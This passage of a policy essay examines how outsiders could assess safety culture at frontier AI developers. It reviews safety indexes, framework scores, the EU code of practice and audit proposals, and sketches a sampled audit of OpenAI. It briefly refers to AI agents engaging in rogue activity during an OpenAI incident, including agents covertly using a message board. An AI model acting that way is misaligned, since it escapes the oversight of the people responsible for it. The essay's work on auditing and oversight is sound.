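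The researchers got a much more complete dataset only near the end of their visit. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that their understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" during their final time on site. If the visit had ended a day or two earlier, they might have published a noticeably different account. They never got access to the unreleased model that 95% of the agents ran on.

These limits may have innocent explanations. The amount of material was enormous, people wanted answers quickly, and no law required OpenAI to invite anyone. METR had itself suggested that a narrow first inquiry could establish basic facts before a full one, which might take months. But the company under investigation chose the investigators and the dates, so readers can't rule out that the other 37 days would have looked worse.

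Politicians have tried to get more information from developers. Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records of how it had handled rogue AI activity, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. He had already called the decision to continue testing reckless, so he is not a neutral assessor. The company can also decide how fully to answer a letter like his.

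### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The best-known comparison of AI developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition appeared in July. The institute's staff collected mostly public evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains and sent the companies a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to points, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

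| Company | Overall grade | Points | Governance and accountability | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | 0.47 | F | No |
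| Mistral (France) | F | 0.33 | F | No |

The indicator closest to safety culture is one of four in the governance domain. It covers whether employees feel safe reporting concerns, judged from leaders' behaviour, past incidents and outside evidence. Another indicator, on risk governance, also covers culture, among other things. If the experts gave the four governance indicators equal weight, a company that raised its grade for reporting culture from an F to an A would gain only about 0.17 points overall, less than half the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute acknowledges that its method "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

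The index does sometimes identify a difference between a company's policy and its conduct. It rates Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. It also notes that outsiders cannot tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a launch without the executives' consent. Someone assessing safety culture would want many more findings like these.

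OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment because it ran a broad range of tests and used outside testers. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, about a week after an OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board. The experts may have been right about the tests, but they had no way of knowing how staff were handling the results.

Small differences between companies' grades warrant caution. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so a C could reflect agreement or sharp disagreement. The institute is also a campaigning organization. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and a careful company might have declined to sign.

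### Marks for written promises

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and quoted the sentences behind each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices from all the frameworks would have scored 54%.

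Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk because its framework described the post in detail. Three companies that mentioned a similar role got 25%, and most of the others got nothing. Anthropic's score did not depend on whether the executive had read test results or stopped any launches. xAI's 50% for risk culture has the same weakness, because xAI earned it by stating that it might survey employees. A company could quickly raise either score by adding a paragraph.

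These scores therefore measure espoused values, as the researchers largely recognize. They are still useful because an assessor can later compare a company's written promises with what it did. Vague promises make this comparison harder. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development, so a company could skip those steps without breaking a promise.

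The two ratings also overlap. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used some of the same evidence, so their agreement in ranking Anthropic first is weaker support for that ranking than it would be if the ratings were independent.

### What the European code asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers safety culture in more depth than either rating. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

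That chapter calls for companies to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples. In such a culture, leaders explain the safety framework to staff, who can challenge decisions about risk. Pay and other incentives discourage excessive risk-taking. People use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report. Staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. Most of these are things a company does, so they are better evidence than a statement that safety comes first. But they are only examples, and the code doesn't specify how many people must answer a survey or who should run it.

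AI companies send the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and reports on their models. Since August 2026, the office has also been able to demand further documents, test models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. These powers mainly concern documents and models. The office has no inspectors stationed at the companies, and the public sees at most summaries of what it receives. The office could learn a good deal about safety culture by asking each company for its most recent staff survey, including the exact questions, the response rate and separate results for safety testers.

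### Proposals for closer access

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes private auditors under public oversight, with four levels of assurance. At level 1, auditors spend a few weeks on one AI system and largely rely on the company's own statements about everything else. At level 2, they spend months at the company, read records of decisions and past incidents, and interview staff in several departments. At level 3, they stay for years and can examine any decision and read internal messages about safety. Level 4 adds unannounced inspections and several separate teams, and is meant to detect deliberate deception.

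The paper recommends level 2 for the leading developers in the near term. That is the lowest level useful for assessing safety culture, because a level 1 auditor can't detect a gap between what a company's documents describe and what its staff do. The paper proposes that auditors examine culture once or twice a year because it changes slowly. Twice a year seems wiser at a company like Anthropic, where most of the staff had arrived within ten months.

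Someone still has to build this profession. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation much more specific about overriding state laws than about who would carry out assessments. A bill from six House members would require the Commerce Department to accredit auditors, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, but it covers security audits, which might not include safety culture.

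Another proposal is to station evaluators inside the companies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would do this with government staff, and Amodei asked for evaluators inside labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Both proposals would also let the government block dangerous work. Evaluators who were there every day could learn more about a company's habits than any visitor, provided the law let them attend launch meetings. If their job were only to test models, they might never hear the arguments about launch dates.

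Developers could also set up a peer-review body like the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models, but developers would find it much harder to let a rival's engineer read their launch schedules, so the body would need mostly permanent staff. INPO's private grades also did little at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant until the regulator shut it down.

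After an accident, the main need is for an investigator who doesn't have to be invited in by the developer. Common Dreams reports a proposal by Arnold and Llerena for a federal body, modelled on the NTSB, that could compel documents and testimony about serious AI incidents. The NTSB can't order an airline to change anything, but it publishes its findings, and US law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for witnesses to be frank. METR's list of questions for such investigations is mostly about why the models misbehaved. An investigator interested in culture would also ask who knew about the problem, whom they told and who could have stopped the work.

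The cheapest proposal is a regular staff survey run by an outside organization, with the same questions at every developer.

| Proposal | Access | Independence | Power to publish | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private audit at level 2 | Records and interviews over several months | Weak if the company chooses and pays the auditor | A public summary, with the full report for the board | None |
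| Government evaluators inside companies | Daily, if the law includes meetings | Strong at first, but they may grow close to the staff | Depends on the law | Yes, through the government |
| Industry peer review | Expert visits every year or two | Weak, since members pay for it | Little, because grades are private | Only through pressure from other members |
| Accident investigator | Compulsory, but only after an incident | Strong | Full public reports | None |
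| Outside staff survey | What employees are willing to report | Strong if the outsider holds the raw answers | Could publish results for each company | None |

The accident investigator is probably the easiest to justify, because it would leave companies alone until something went wrong. But of the options in the table, only evaluators inside the companies could both see a bad habit before it caused an incident and have the government stop the work. A survey would help them decide which teams to visit first.

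### Objections to letting assessors in

The most serious objection is capture, in which assessors come to serve the companies they assess. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees counts as a threat to the auditor's independence. An auditor whose only clients were six equally large AI developers would get about 17% of its fees from each. Auditors could take clients outside frontier AI, or a public body could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors. The second solution is better because it also stops developers from choosing a lenient auditor. Evaluators working inside companies could move to a different developer every few years, as nuclear inspectors change plants.

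Companies also worry about leaks, with some reason. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But assessing safety culture doesn't require access to a model's weights or training methods. An assessor could establish, for example, that a manager cancelled a test two days before a launch by reading records on the company's premises with the technical details redacted.

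Cost is a weak objection to audits of the largest developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that an audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year above that. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes. Money is less scarce than the time of the few people who understand the tests, and a badly planned audit could take them away from safety work just before a launch. Small developers would need a lighter audit.

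Companies could still stage a good performance for assessors, as Boeing's lawyers tried to prepare its staff for interviews. Records that people made before they knew an assessor was coming are much harder to stage, but the assessor has to choose which ones to read. Suppose a company made 40 launch decisions in a year and rushed the tests for four of them. An assessor who picks 20 of the decisions at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one with rushed tests, but may find none if the company picks the 20.

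### A plan for assessing OpenAI

OpenAI is a good company to plan an assessment for because much about it is already public. Suppose six assessors had three months there with level 2 audit access. Before they arrived, they would write down what they would count as a bad sign, such as a severe alert that ran for more than 30 minutes without anyone pausing the work or showing that the alert was false. They would then ask for a complete list of the past year's launches and large training runs and choose 20 of them at random.

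| Evidence | What the assessors would look for | Can an outsider get it today? |
|---|---|---|
| *Documents:* every version of the safety framework | Limits that OpenAI loosened after a model exceeded them | Yes |
| *Documents:* safety and incident reports | Differences from the internal records | Yes, but OpenAI decides what goes in |
| *Documents:* employment and exit agreements | Terms that discourage criticism | Partly, from former employees |
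| *Records:* alerts since May 2026 | The time from each alert to a pause | No |
| *Records:* planned and finished tests for the 20 cases | Tests that someone dropped, and who asked for it | No |
| *Records:* test results for GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 | Whether the standard for release stayed the same | Partly, from published reports |
| *Records:* repairs promised after the Hugging Face attack | Which are overdue | Only the list, without owners or dates |
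| *Records:* concerns that staff raised | Warnings without an answer, and what happened to the people who gave them | No |
| *Interviews:* the on-call staff of 27 June | Why they let the test continue | No |
| *Interviews:* 60 employees and contractors chosen at random | When people think it is all right to skip a test | No |
| *Interviews:* former employees | Whether they describe the same habits | Yes, if their agreements allow it |
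| *Observation:* launch meetings, on-call shifts and an unannounced drill | Who objects, and whether it changes anything | No |

If 5% of the employees at a company of thousands had seen someone skip a safety test, sixty interviews would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. That person might not admit it, so the assessors would have the test records on hand during the interviews. They would let OpenAI correct factual errors in a draft but not change the conclusions. They would then publish a summary and return six months later to see which fixes had been made.

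Without OpenAI's permission, an outsider could start with the three items marked "yes" by comparing versions of the framework, asking former employees from different teams the same questions, and checking their answers against the published reports. This might uncover bad habits, but it would be much worse at confirming good ones. For example, if a junior tester's doubts delayed a launch by a week, the evidence is probably in an internal message that nobody outside has seen.

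Most of the items marked "no" contain little that would help a rival build a better model. OpenAI could let assessors read the records in a locked room at its offices. If it refused without a good reason, the assessors should count the refusal against the company, a rule that *Frontier AI Auditing* borrows from accounting.
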